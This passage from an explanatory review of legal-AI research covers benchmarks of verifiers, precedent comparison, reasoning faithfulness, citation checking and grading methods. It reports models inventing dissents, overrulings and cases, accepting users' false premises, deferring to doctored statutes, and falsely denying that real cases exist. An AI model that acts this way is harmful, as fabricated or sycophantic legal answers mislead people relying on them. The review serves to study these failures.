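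| Broken chain of evidence | Treating an undated receipt as proof of payment in March | 1.4 |
| Wrong compensation | Awarding a further $2,000 for a $1,000 deposit | 0.6 |
| Wrong division of liability | Making a letting agent pay half without any legal basis | 0.4 |
| Unenforceable judgment | Ordering payment from a company that no longer exists | 0.4 |

Only two of the error types, the mismatch with the facts and the broken chain of evidence, mainly concern whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. Most of the others are errors of law or omissions, and correcting misapplied principles helped most. In one case, a woman sued a railway company after slipping in a station. The system first treated the company as liable whether or not it had been careful. After looking up the statute, the system applied the correct standard, reasonable care, and rejected her claim.

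The full system matched the Hong Kong courts' decisions on whether to support the plaintiff's claim in 80.27% of cases. The same underlying model, trained to predict judgments directly, matched them in 72.37%. Without the step-by-step checks, the system scored 74.49%, so the checks account for 5.8 points of the 7.9-point gain.

These figures measure agreement with the court's decision, which a model can reach through bad reasoning. The verifier's training partly shares this weakness, because one of its three scores depends on how often a step leads to the court's result. Using the lowest of the three scores limits this problem, since a step also has to be rated correct. The verifier was right on 85.7% of 160 steps that people had labeled.

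The case descriptions may also have made the task easier than real judging. GPT-4 expanded them using the court's reasoning and judgment, so that they would contain enough facts to reach the same decision. GPT-4 and human reviewers then screened out descriptions that gave away the result, but judges tend to emphasize the facts that support their decisions when they summarize a case.

### Comparing a case with a precedent

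Lawyers in common law systems also have to argue about whether an earlier case is similar enough to follow. Researchers model such arguments with factors, which are typical facts that favor one side. If the tenant in *Moss* had registered the houseboat as a home address and Dana had not, that difference would be a distinction, because Dana would lack a fact that helped the earlier winner. It would also be a distinction if Dana took the boat out every weekend and the tenant in *Moss* did not, because that new fact favors the side that lost the earlier case.

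Some distinctions matter more than others. Registering the address supports a broader point, that the boat was the tenant's home. If Dana slept on board every night, Dana's lawyer can downplay the missing registration, because sleeping there supports the same point. If nothing else in Dana's case supports it, the landlord's lawyer can emphasize the gap. A single fact can support several broader points, so lawyers can sometimes emphasize a distinction on one point and downplay it on another. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, use this definition:

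> significant distinction = can be emphasized and cannot be downplayed

One study generated pairs of imaginary trade secret cases with four factors each and used a program to work out the right answers. It tested five reasoning models from 2025 and one version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning on three tasks of 253 questions each.

| Task | Reasoning models | Qwen3 without extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
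| List all the distinctions | 100% | 100% |
| Say whether a given distinction can be emphasized, and whether it can be downplayed | 65–92% | 30% |
| List all the significant distinctions | 11–34% | 0% |

The scoring explains some of what the researchers call a collapse in the last result, because a list counted as right only if it was perfect. In the example they print, the two cases differ in four ways. A model that judged each distinction correctly 79% of the time, as the reasoning version of Qwen3 did in the second task, would get all four right about 38% of the time, and Qwen3 actually scored 34%. The same calculation for GPT-5, which scored 92% on the second task, gives about 72%, but no model got more than 34% of the lists right, so GPT-5 evidently also had trouble combining the steps.

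In one of the errors, gpt-oss-120b was deciding whether a fact that favored the plaintiff was a significant difference from the precedent. It found nothing in the precedent that supported the same broader issue, and concluded that nobody could downplay the difference. The conclusion followed from the premise, but the premise was false, because the model had overlooked another fact in the precedent that supported the issue in a different way.

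The cases in this test were lists of labeled factors, so the models did not have to read opinions or work out which facts mattered. In practice, lawyers also disagree about how strongly one fact supports another. The results therefore show how well models follow a complicated definition, which is only part of arguing from precedent.

Models can also argue from a comparison that doesn't exist. In a three-ply argument, one side cites a precedent, the other side distinguishes it or cites a different case, and the first side replies. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) calls this format one of the main contributions of HYPO-style reasoning, named after an early computer program that argued from cases. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, built an automatic test of whether three-ply arguments written by language models stick to the factors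 in the cases, and whether the models decline to argue when they should.

An invented factor, such as a written lease that the tenant in *Moss* never had, can make a bad comparison look convincing. If two cases have no relevant facts in common, a model should offer no analogy. Zhang, Gray and colleagues conclude that models need to get significantly better at abstaining and at following instructions about what not to do before lawyers can rely on them for substantive argument.

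*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests whether models abstain, using multiple-choice questions in which a model has to pick the holding that fits an extract from a court opinion. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the correct holding is missing and the right answer is "none of these". A model that always chose a holding could therefore score at most 69%.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning when they got the answer wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning made the answers worse.

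A better test is to give the same questions to two versions of one model, one with extended reasoning and one without. Three of the studies did this with Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights.

| Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasizing and downplaying a distinction (accuracy) | 30% | 79% |
| Listing all significant distinctions (accuracy) | 0% | 34% |
| German exam cases (points out of 100) | 37.8 | 41.3 |
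| Short German questions (points out of 100) | 63.3 | 67.3 |
| Chinese case analysis (share of marks) | 65.6% | 64.3% |

Extended reasoning helped a lot on the artificial case comparisons and little on the other tasks. The comparisons included every definition and fact needed, so a model could succeed by working through them. The German and Chinese questions also required knowledge of the law, and reasoning for longer doesn't help a model that doesn't know the relevant statute. In the exam answers, both versions wrote out their analysis, so even the one without extended reasoning did some reasoning.

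The reasoning version made small gains in Germany, but on the short questions it cost Nagl and colleagues about 43 times as much per answer. For the exam cases, they used only the 15 tasks written for the study, which yielded about 30 answers per version, so the 3.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Extended reasoning did not improve case analysis for two other models in the Chinese test. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64% with or without it, and a smaller Qwen3 model fell from 60% to 51% with it.

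### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Even a coherent argument may not be the reason for a model's answer. A model might favor Dana because the question sounds sympathetic to tenants, and then write a correct argument from section 12. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authority in a question by changing the authority and keeping the facts the same. If it does, the verdict should change whenever the new authority requires a different result. In an invented example, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. A model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits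 torture and inhuman treatment.

The test of this pair of articles used 30 real cases. Six models named the article they were asked about in 80% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts changed between the two articles in only 31% to 59% of cases. An unchanged verdict is often correct, though, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Rewording the question without changing the article changed the verdict 14% to 23% of the time in the five models tested for this, so some of the changes between articles were probably noise.

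In a test of 30 cases on confidentiality agreements, researchers swapped one contract obligation for another. The swap changed the right answer in 12 cases, so a model had to change its verdict to get both versions right. The six models did so in only six to eight of those 12 cases.

This shows that naming the right authority is poor evidence that the verdict depends on that authority. The result doesn't establish that the reasoning was unfaithful, because a model that misread the clause and accurately reported its mistaken reasoning would fail in the same way. With 12 cases per model, the exact rates are very uncertain.

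In another experiment, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent in an extract with "Doe v. Roe" and asked the models to choose the precedent's holding from five options. The models changed their choice at most 22% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the rest of the extract may have contained enough information to choose correctly. If so, a lawyer wouldn't have needed the name either.

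All seven models in the study had downloadable weights and between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the leading commercial models might behave differently. The prompts also included an instruction to name an authority, which makes it less surprising that the models nearly always did.

For a lawyer checking a draft, faithfulness is less important than whether the argument is coherent and accurate. Dana's claim depends on section 12, *Moss* and the dates, however the model arrived at its answer. Faithfulness matters more to an agency that wants to use a model to decide thousands of deposit claims. If the agency approves the model because its explanations cite the right rule, but the verdicts depend on something else, the explanations won't reliably show how the model will decide the next claim.

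## Answers that follow the user's mistake or change when the question is repeated

A model's answer can depend on things that have no bearing on the law, such as what the user already believes, how official a pasted text looks, and chance.

False-premise compliance means answering as if the user's mistaken assumption about the law were true. Suppose Dana asks, "Why did *Moss* decide that houseboats aren't dwellings?" when *Moss* decided that they are. A model that complies will explain the imaginary ruling. Unlike a lawyer, who can read the case before asking about it, Dana may only have heard of it from a neighbor. Dahl and colleagues point out that people researching an unfamiliar subject may not realize that their question contains a mistake.

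Deference to claimed authority means accepting a statement because it seems to come from an authoritative source. Dana's landlord might send a letter quoting an "amended section 12" with a 45-day limit. If Dana pastes the letter into a chatbot and the chatbot applies the 45 days, the landlord's claim appears to have independent support. A lawyer would look up the statute instead. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) warns against treating deference to sources as the same as agreement with users.

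A model is unstable when it gives different answers to the same question. Someone like Dana will probably ask once and act on the reply, without knowing that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. A lawyer is more likely to recognize that a question is open.

### Invented dissents and overrulings

In 2023 ChatGPT invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case, although she had joined the majority. Dahl and colleagues tested four models for this kind of mistake. They asked what a named judge had argued in dissent in a real case where that judge had written no dissent, and in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled. Each test used 1,000 cases per court level, and any reply that didn't supply the requested information counted as acceptable.

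For comparison, the last column of the table shows how often the models failed to give the right year when asked the same question about 279 cases that the Court really had overruled.

| Model | Described an invented dissent, Supreme Court | Described an invented dissent, courts of appeals | Gave a year for an invented overruling | Got the year of a real overruling wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% | 81% |
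| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% | 92% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% | 97% |

The overruling question ended with "Provide the year only", which may have made models less likely to point out the false premise. The dissent question had no such instruction, and GPT-4 still usually answered as if the false premise were true.

Llama 2 seems to have done best, but it often rejected the dissent question by falsely stating that the case or the judge did not exist. The researchers still scored these replies as successful rejections. The last column suggests a similar problem with overrulings. A model that denied every overruling would score 0% on the invented ones and 100% on the real ones, and Llama 2 came close to that. Someone who asked such a model about *Moss* might be told that the case does not exist.

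A fair test therefore needs questions with true premises too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used both kinds to test a small model that runs on users' own devices, though its questions were not about law. The model made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions, at least 42 percentage points more than comparable models. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so its weakness was the opposite of Llama 2's.

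### Why legal research tools did better

Magesh and colleagues included 22 false-premise questions in their test of research tools, and accuracy was higher on these than on any other type. Ten were requests for a case that held the opposite of a real case from the same jurisdiction, such as a Colorado case awarding attorney's fees to people who represent themselves. Another ten were requests for cases supporting absurd propositions, such as one about the theft of sunlight from solar panels, and two were about the fictional Judge Wilgarten.

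Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional interference can, and cited cases. Ask Practical Law AI rarely hallucinated on these questions, mostly because it declined to answer them.

Several things could explain why these results look so much better than those of Dahl and colleagues. A model asked for a case can easily reply that there isn't one, while a question about what a judge argued in a dissent assumes that the judge dissented. The absurd propositions were also easy to recognize as false. A tool with a database can search for a case and find nothing, but GPT-4 did well without a database, so searching can't be the whole explanation. This was a later version of GPT-4 than the earlier study used, which may have helped.

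Both studies scored answers leniently, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the difference. Magesh and colleagues counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct, although it doesn't correct the user's mistaken belief. The small number of questions is a bigger concern, because even a tool that handled all 22 properly could have a true failure rate of up to about 13%.

The good results on the 22 questions also don't show that the tools would avoid this error on others. In an earlier trial, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell* and added more false information about the case.

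Real users often include a mistake in a long account of what happened to them. *DLawBench* (2026) tests this with multi-turn legal consultations, and uses court records to check whether a model has examined the client's version independently. It found that models could adopt the client's framing and then use real legal knowledge to support it, or invent support for it. If Dana said the landlord had "stolen" the deposit, such a model might argue that this was theft without checking whether the landlord had returned the money.

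### Misleading legal texts

The most detailed evidence on deference to legal texts comes from *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about European Union law. Each question concerned two legal documents from between 1953 and 2025, one of which changed the effect of the other, for instance by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The model had to work out which rule applied after the change.

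The models answered first from memory, then with the true texts, and finally with altered ones. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, made the alterations, which were of four types:

- changing the dates on which a rule applied
- changing its territory or exceptions
- changing how provisions ranked or depended on each other
- adding side information that suggested a wrong reading

One question asked which rules governed catches of herring and saithe (a fish related to cod) on December 30, 1983. Under the true texts, a new regulation covered saithe, but herring stayed under an older one. In the altered version, the new regulation seemed to cover both fish. Its title included "UNIFORM", a clause applied it to "all fishing voyages" completed after publication, and the herring provisions had moved elsewhere.

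The prompt warned that the texts might be incomplete or incorrect and let the models use their own knowledge. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | From memory | With true texts | With altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | 80% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53% | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 88% | 14% |
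| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% |

Six of the seven models did worse than chance with the altered texts, so the texts must have led them to particular wrong answers. Gemini got wrong at least 80% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. It was most vulnerable on questions about implicit repeal, where one law replaces another without expressly repealing it. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 99% with the true texts to 5% with the altered ones. Small alterations caused much of the drop in accuracy. Changing only a fifth of the text cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88% to 36%.

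It is debatable whether following such a text is a failure. A lawyer who had only the altered fishing regulation would probably get the answer wrong too. But unlike the models in this test, a lawyer could look up the official version.

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that stronger models resist misleading authority less. Part of their evidence is a "citation sycophancy index", in which a lower score means less resistance. With *T* for accuracy with true texts and *A* for accuracy with altered ones, it simplifies:

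> index = 1 − (*T* − *A*) ÷ (1 − *A*) = (1 − *T*) ÷ (1 − *A*)

The index is therefore the error rate with true texts divided by the error rate with altered ones. A model that gets better at reading true texts gets a worse score, even if it handles altered texts as before. Llama 3.1 has the best score, 47%, partly because it got 32% of the questions wrong with the true texts. The accuracy figures support the more modest conclusion that the models best at using true texts were usually also among the most easily misled by altered ones.

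The researchers also argue that law is more vulnerable than medicine, but when given altered texts, four of the seven models scored lower on medical questions than on legal ones. The difference the researchers report comes mainly from the two GPT-OSS models, which scored over 50% on the medical questions. None of the seven was a leading model by the time the study appeared, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots.

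A related test replaced the right option in standard law exam questions with a statement that none of the options was correct. Gemini's average accuracy fell from 87% to 52%. An exam question implies that one of its listed answers is right, and the model often answered as if that were true.

### The same question asked twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured instability on 500 questions based on US courts of appeals decisions in which the judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognize the case. The researchers then asked the models which party should win.

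The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, with identical wording and the temperature set to 0. Stability was the share of the 20 answers that chose the more common winner, so a split of 14 to 6 gave 70%. A question counted as unstable if even one answer differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
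| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%). Its temperature was fixed at 1, which makes some variation likely.

These rates overstate how often a user would notice a change. A model that picks the same side 95% of the time has a 64% chance of picking the other side at least once in 20 answers, but only about a 10% chance of contradicting itself if someone asks twice. Many of the questions on which GPT-4o and Gemini changed their answers showed only this mild instability.

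The companies don't publish enough detail to explain why the answers varied even at temperature 0, but the researchers suggest that different servers may round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the analysis may then change too.

The difficulty of the questions explains only part of the instability. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions. That is about twice the 11 or 12 expected if their instability were unrelated, but the correlations between the models were weak. Choosing a different model could therefore change which clients got inconsistent advice.

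### Disputed questions and settled law

A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one commercial speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

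Different answers to such questions can both be defensible, as *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out. The main fault is presenting one of them as the only answer. Consistency would not fix this. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times to 89% of the questions, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. A user who repeated a question to check the answer could become confident about something on which judges had disagreed. Instability is more serious if a model decides cases, because the result then depends partly on luck, and Virginia's Supreme Court has removed a judge from office for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss.

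When a model gives two conflicting answers about settled law, at least one must be wrong. GPT-4 contradicted itself in this way when Dahl and colleagues asked it for Supreme Court holdings. Repeating the question is a poor way to check an answer here too. In the earlier example of Arden's deposit deadline, asking twice at temperature 1 would give Dana two different answers 54% of the time. Matching answers would usually be wrong, because both would be the outdated "45" 36% of the time and the correct "30" only 9% of the time.

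Newer models may be more consistent, as GPT-5 was on reworded questions about ordinary meaning, but 2026 studies of other legal tasks still find variation. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 judgments twice. The overlap (F1) between its two lists was 78%, compared with 88% between two human experts. For the citations attached to those issues, the overlap was 73% for the model and 97% for the experts. The experts agreed on nearly all the citations, which suggests that the model's variation there had little to do with unsettled law.

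Stable answers can also be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) collected 12 responses from Gemini 3.5 Flash for each of 30 items in a document-labeling task, with some changes to the request's layout. The model gave the same label every time for 25 items, but four of those labels were wrong.

### Trusting the user's text or correcting it

A model that always accepts the user's text will repeat the landlord's false 45-day limit, but always relying on what it learned in training may lead it to reject the current section 12, because the training text mostly described the old version. Developers can't remove both risks by making models more or less likely to accept what users write.

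The figures from Molfetta and colleagues give a rough idea of the balance. With *M* for accuracy from memory, a model that uses every text it receives will do better than one that ignores them all as long as

> share of misleading texts < (*T* − *M*) ÷ (*T* − *A*)

The limit is about 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and ranges from 38% to 59% for the other models. Trusting texts therefore makes sense when most of them are genuine, as they should be in a good legal database. It makes less sense for a letter from the other side in a dispute, who has a reason to mislead. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, although a false deadline can make someone lose their whole claim.

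A system that can search can do better by checking the text against the official source and reporting any conflict. It could tell Dana that the letter gives 45 days, the current statute gives 30, and the limit changed in 2020. A system that can't search can at least tell Dana which statement to verify.

Refusing to answer does not correct the user's mistake. In their example about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent, Taranukhin and Shwartz give a failing grade to a reply that declines to discuss Supreme Court opinions without a citation. The reply contains nothing false, but the user still believes that she dissented. Their preferred reply states that the premise is wrong and that she joined the majority.

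## How the failures are measured and detected

The error rates quoted so far range from about 1% to 89%, partly because researchers counted different things. Even one answer can produce very different rates. Suppose a model replies to Dana:

> Your landlord had 30 days to return the deposit (section 12). A moored houseboat is a dwelling (*Moss v. Hale*), as the court also held in *Pike v. Lowell*. Landlords also owe interest on late deposits (*Moss v. Hale*). Your landlord took 40 days and therefore owes you a further $1,000.

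Suppose also that Arden has no rule about interest. Two of the answer's five claims are then false: the one about *Pike*, which doesn't exist, and the one about interest. The answer contains four citations to three different sources.

| What the grader counts | Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final results | 0 | 1 answer | 0% |
| Citations to sources that don't exist | 1 | 4 citations | 25% |
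| Different sources that don't exist | 1 | 3 sources | 33% |
| False claims | 2 | 5 claims | 40% |
| Citations that are invented or don't support the claim | 2 | 4 citations | 50% |
| Citations missing from a database that lacks *Moss* | 3 | 4 citations | 75% |
| Answers with any false claim or misused source | 1 | 1 answer | 100% |

Magesh and colleagues used the last and strictest of these rules, while the experiment on eight generations of ChatGPT counted citations. Readers therefore can't tell which system was more reliable by comparing a rate of 17% from the first study with 6.57% from the second.

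The share of answers containing an error also rises with answer length. If 5% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, 23% of its five-claim answers will contain at least one error, compared with 64% of its 20-claim answers.

Hallucination rates also depend on how refusals are counted. If a model gives one hallucinated answer and declines three other questions, it has hallucinated in 25% of its replies but in 100% of the questions it answered. Dahl and colleagues calculated their rates as a share of all replies. Magesh and colleagues did too, but they also counted incomplete answers separately, so readers can work out both figures.

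### When the database is incomplete

The cheapest way to check citations is to look them up automatically, but a real source that is missing from the database will look invented. With *f* for the share of citations that are false and *c* for the share of real ones that the database holds,

> share that look false = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *c*)

If five of 100 citations are false, a database that holds 80% of real sources will lack 19 of the 95 real ones, so 24% of the citations will look false. At 95% coverage, 9.75% will. This assumes that no false citation matches an entry and that the database is equally likely to hold each real source the model cites.

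*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) showed how large this effect can be. Four commercial models each answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and a program looked up every article they cited in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. The database was first built in May 2026 from about 467,000 citations. By early July a routine update had expanded it to 331 million citations from 58 million decisions, and Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers again.

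| Model | May database, average per answer | May database, all citations pooled | Updated database, average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 26.7% | 0.3% |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 17.7% | 21.2% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 17.8% | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 20.9% | 22.2% | 1.1% |

The apparent error rate fell from 15–21% to about 1% or less without any change in the answers. Claude Haiku dropped from first place to third, swapping places with Nova Pro. The ranking also depended on whether errors were averaged by answer or by citation. With the May database, Haiku did best when each answer counted equally but worst when all the citations were pooled, because pooling gives more weight to answers with many citations.

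None of these rankings is reliable. When Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times, no two models' average scores differed by more than chance could explain, at any database size. A larger set of questions might reveal a real difference, but once the database was nearly complete, almost every citation passed, which left little to compare.

Scores from the May database mostly reflected how often courts cite an article. If a database holds a random 0.15% of all citations, an article that courts have cited 1,000 times has a 78% chance of appearing in it, and one they have cited 100 times has a 14% chance. Simulating this sampling with the larger database reproduced the May scores to within two percentage points on average. The simple formula's second assumption therefore fails in a predictable direction, making a model that cites obscure law look less accurate than one that cites only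 famous provisions.

Checking the flagged citations by hand confirmed this. Ovcharov had looked up 54 articles that the May database flagged in the answers of a fifth system, LEX Chat, and all 54 were real. They included six consecutive articles of the Customs Code, cited in answer to a question about customs violations. The updated database flagged only four articles in all. Two were invented, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. One was real, but no court in the database had cited it. The fourth may have been repealed, but Ovcharov could not confirm this.

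Ovcharov has withdrawn the paper's earlier interpretation of the May figures as hallucination rates. The new figures of 0.1% to 1.1% aren't full hallucination rates either, because the program recognized only citations to the constitution and 16 legal codes and did not check whether an article was relevant or in force. The way refusals are counted also affects the scores. LEX Chat cited nothing in 21 of its 100 answers. The results exclude such answers, but the formal definition of the score counts them as perfect. Applying that definition would have lowered LEX Chat's apparent error rate in May from 12.7% to 10.0%.

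### People, marking schemes and models as graders

A database can't show whether *Moss* supports a claim about interest, so someone has to read the case. The judgment of trained people is the usual standard, but they sometimes disagree. In Magesh and colleagues' study, two graders disagreed on about one answer in seven.

Kappa can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. For *Is this Citation on Point?*, three legal analysts judged whether each of ten citations in legal briefs supported the text. All three agreed on eight, but kappa was −0.07, which is worse than chance. These figures would fit if the analysts gave the same label to all eight and one analyst dissented on each of the other two. Pairs of analysts would then agree 86.7% of the time, but with so few dissenting labels, chance alone would produce 87.6%. Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for lopsided labels, was 0.85. With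 only ten citations, none of these numbers is precise.

Experts can make grading more consistent by writing a rubric, a list of points to check, for each question. The grader then checks whether Dana's answer states the 30-day limit and mentions the forwarding address, rather than deciding whether it is good. Writing rubrics takes a lot of work. PLAWBENCH, the Chinese test described earlier, has about 12,500 marking points for 850 questions, and Hu and colleagues conclude that relying on handwritten rubrics makes such tests hard to scale up. A rubric can also miss errors that its writers did not foresee, such as the invention of *Pike v. Lowell* in response to Dana's question.

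Many researchers use an LLM judge, a model that grades other models' answers, and check a sample of its grades against human ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) did this for answers to questions about statutes, *NormasTCU* (2026) for the relevance of search results in Brazilian law, and Zhou and colleagues for the errors of legal agents.

| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
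|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Case Law* | kappa = 0.88 | 88.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| *NormasTCU* | kappa = 0.55 to 0.73 | kappa = 0.32 to 0.53 |

A judge model can agree with people on most answers and still have a bias that changes the measured error rate. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge marked 37.9% of GPT-4o's answers wrong, while people marked only 28.0% wrong. In most disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, sometimes because it was correct but not specific enough. In *NormasTCU*, the judge models were too generous instead. Either bias would distort an estimate of how often a system is wrong, but it would matter little for comparing two systems if it affected both equally.

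Model graders also tend to agree with each other more than human graders do. In *NormasTCU*, kappa between model graders ranged from 0.63 to 0.91. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three models with three human examiners on 15 Thai bar exam essays. Average kappa between the models was 0.71, about 1.5 times the average between the examiners. Most of the gap came from three answers on a point that the regulations did not cover. Without those three, the two groups were about equally consistent. Agreement among models on an unsettled question is weak evidence that their grades are right, because it may only mean that they share a habit.

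### What self-contradiction misses

The contradiction test used by Dahl and colleagues can miss many incorrect statements of holdings. *Who Checks the Citations?* took 300 statements from their study, of which the test had cleared 115 and flagged 185. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the cleared statements were wrong.

Of the 300 statements, 42 were true, so at least 73 of the 115 that passed the test (63%) and at least 143 of the 185 that it flagged (77%) were false. A contradiction was therefore good evidence of an error, but consistency was poor evidence of accuracy. The 42 out of 300 is not an accuracy rate for any model, because the sample mixed four models and favored statements that had passed.

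The test can miss vague answers as well as mistakes that a model makes twice. For example, "The court considered whether the statute covered the houseboat" will not contradict much, but it doesn't state a holding.

### Scoring everything an agent does

LexAgentHallu, by Zhou and colleagues, tests legal agents on Chinese law. It divides its 27 kinds of error into two layers because an agent can go wrong in its searches as well as in its answer.

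| Layer | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent says about the law | Authority | Invented source, real source misused, wrong paragraph |
| | Doctrine | Missed exception, wrong legal consequence |
| | Procedure | Wrong court, deadline or type of appeal |
| | Application to the facts | Invented fact, parties mixed up |
| How the agent works | Planning and reasoning | Deciding too early, contradicting itself |
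| | Memory | Forgetting what the user asked |
| | Use of tools | Searching in the wrong place, misreading a result |

A model drafted a checklist of possible legal errors for each of the 3,414 questions, and legal experts corrected the checklists. An LLM judge then read the agent's whole run, including its searches, using a separate prompt for each of the seven categories.

Zhou and colleagues report two main scores. Frequency is the share of runs with at least one error, and density is the share of applicable kinds of error that a run contains, averaged across runs. If 20 kinds of error applied to Dana's question and the answer contained two of them, the run would score 100% on frequency but 10% on density. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a framework called ReAct, had the lowest frequency of any system, the 89% quoted earlier, but its density for legal errors was only 28%.

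On average, 68% of the runs in which agents answered objective questions correctly still contained an error about the law, and 37% contained an error in how the agent worked.

These frequencies depend heavily on the judge's accuracy, and the judge disagreed with experts on 13.1% of the decisions they checked. If a judge wrongly reported an error in 5% of its checks, a flawless run with 20 independent checks would have a 64% chance of counting as a hallucination. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the disagreements split between false alarms and missed errors, so the size of this effect is unknown. Density is less sensitive to false alarms, since the same judge would raise a flawless run's density by only five percentage points on average.

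The errors also tended to occur together. Runs that confused the rank of legal sources also mixed up competing legal doctrines about seven times as often as expected by chance. Mistakes about deadlines and the route for an appeal occurred together 2.8 times as often as chance would predict. Counting each kind of error separately can therefore make one misunderstanding look like several.

### Finding bad citations in a brief

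Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test how well AI systems catch errors in documents whose author is unknown. It contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which are faulty. The researchers took 1,000 of the excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are the statements of holdings described above.

GPT-5 could search CourtListener and the web, read opinions, and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues also tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8. The table gives recall, the share of planted or existing errors that each system found in the 390 test excerpts.

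| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Random numbers in a made-up series of law reports | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Name or citation swapped with another case's | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | Changed to another page of the same case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
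| Misdescribed case | Holding altered, or stated wrongly by a model | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5's perfect score on nonexistent citations probably overstates its ability, because a made-up series of reports is easier to spot than an invented case in a real series. Across all types, its recall was 84.4% with tools and 58.2% without them.

Recall says nothing about false alarms. Precision does, since it is the share of flags that are right. The score called F1 combines the two, so precision can be worked out from GPT-5's F1 of 55.0%:

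> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
>
> precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 41%

About four in ten of GPT-5's flags were right, compared with 76.1% of Claude Code's. However, Claude Code found fewer of the errors, with a recall of 62.8%.

Both systems would have lower precision on most real documents, because about a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are faulty. To estimate the drop, one has to allow for how Liu and colleagues scored the flags. They counted stretches of text, such as a citation, a quotation or a description of a case, and accepted a flag if it overlapped with the faulty text by containing it or being contained in it. Setting the flags against the number of citations gives about 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations for GPT-5 and six for Claude Code. If those numbers and recall stay the same, precision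 falls as follows:

| Share of citations that are faulty | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (LePhantomCite) | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations, five of them faulty, GPT-5 would find about four of the five and raise 38 false alarms. Claude Code would find about three and raise six. A court clerk with time to check every flagged citation might prefer GPT-5, since a missed error could affect the case. Someone who has to screen hundreds of briefs would probably find GPT-5 unusable. These are rough estimates, because real briefs will have a different mix of errors from the test.

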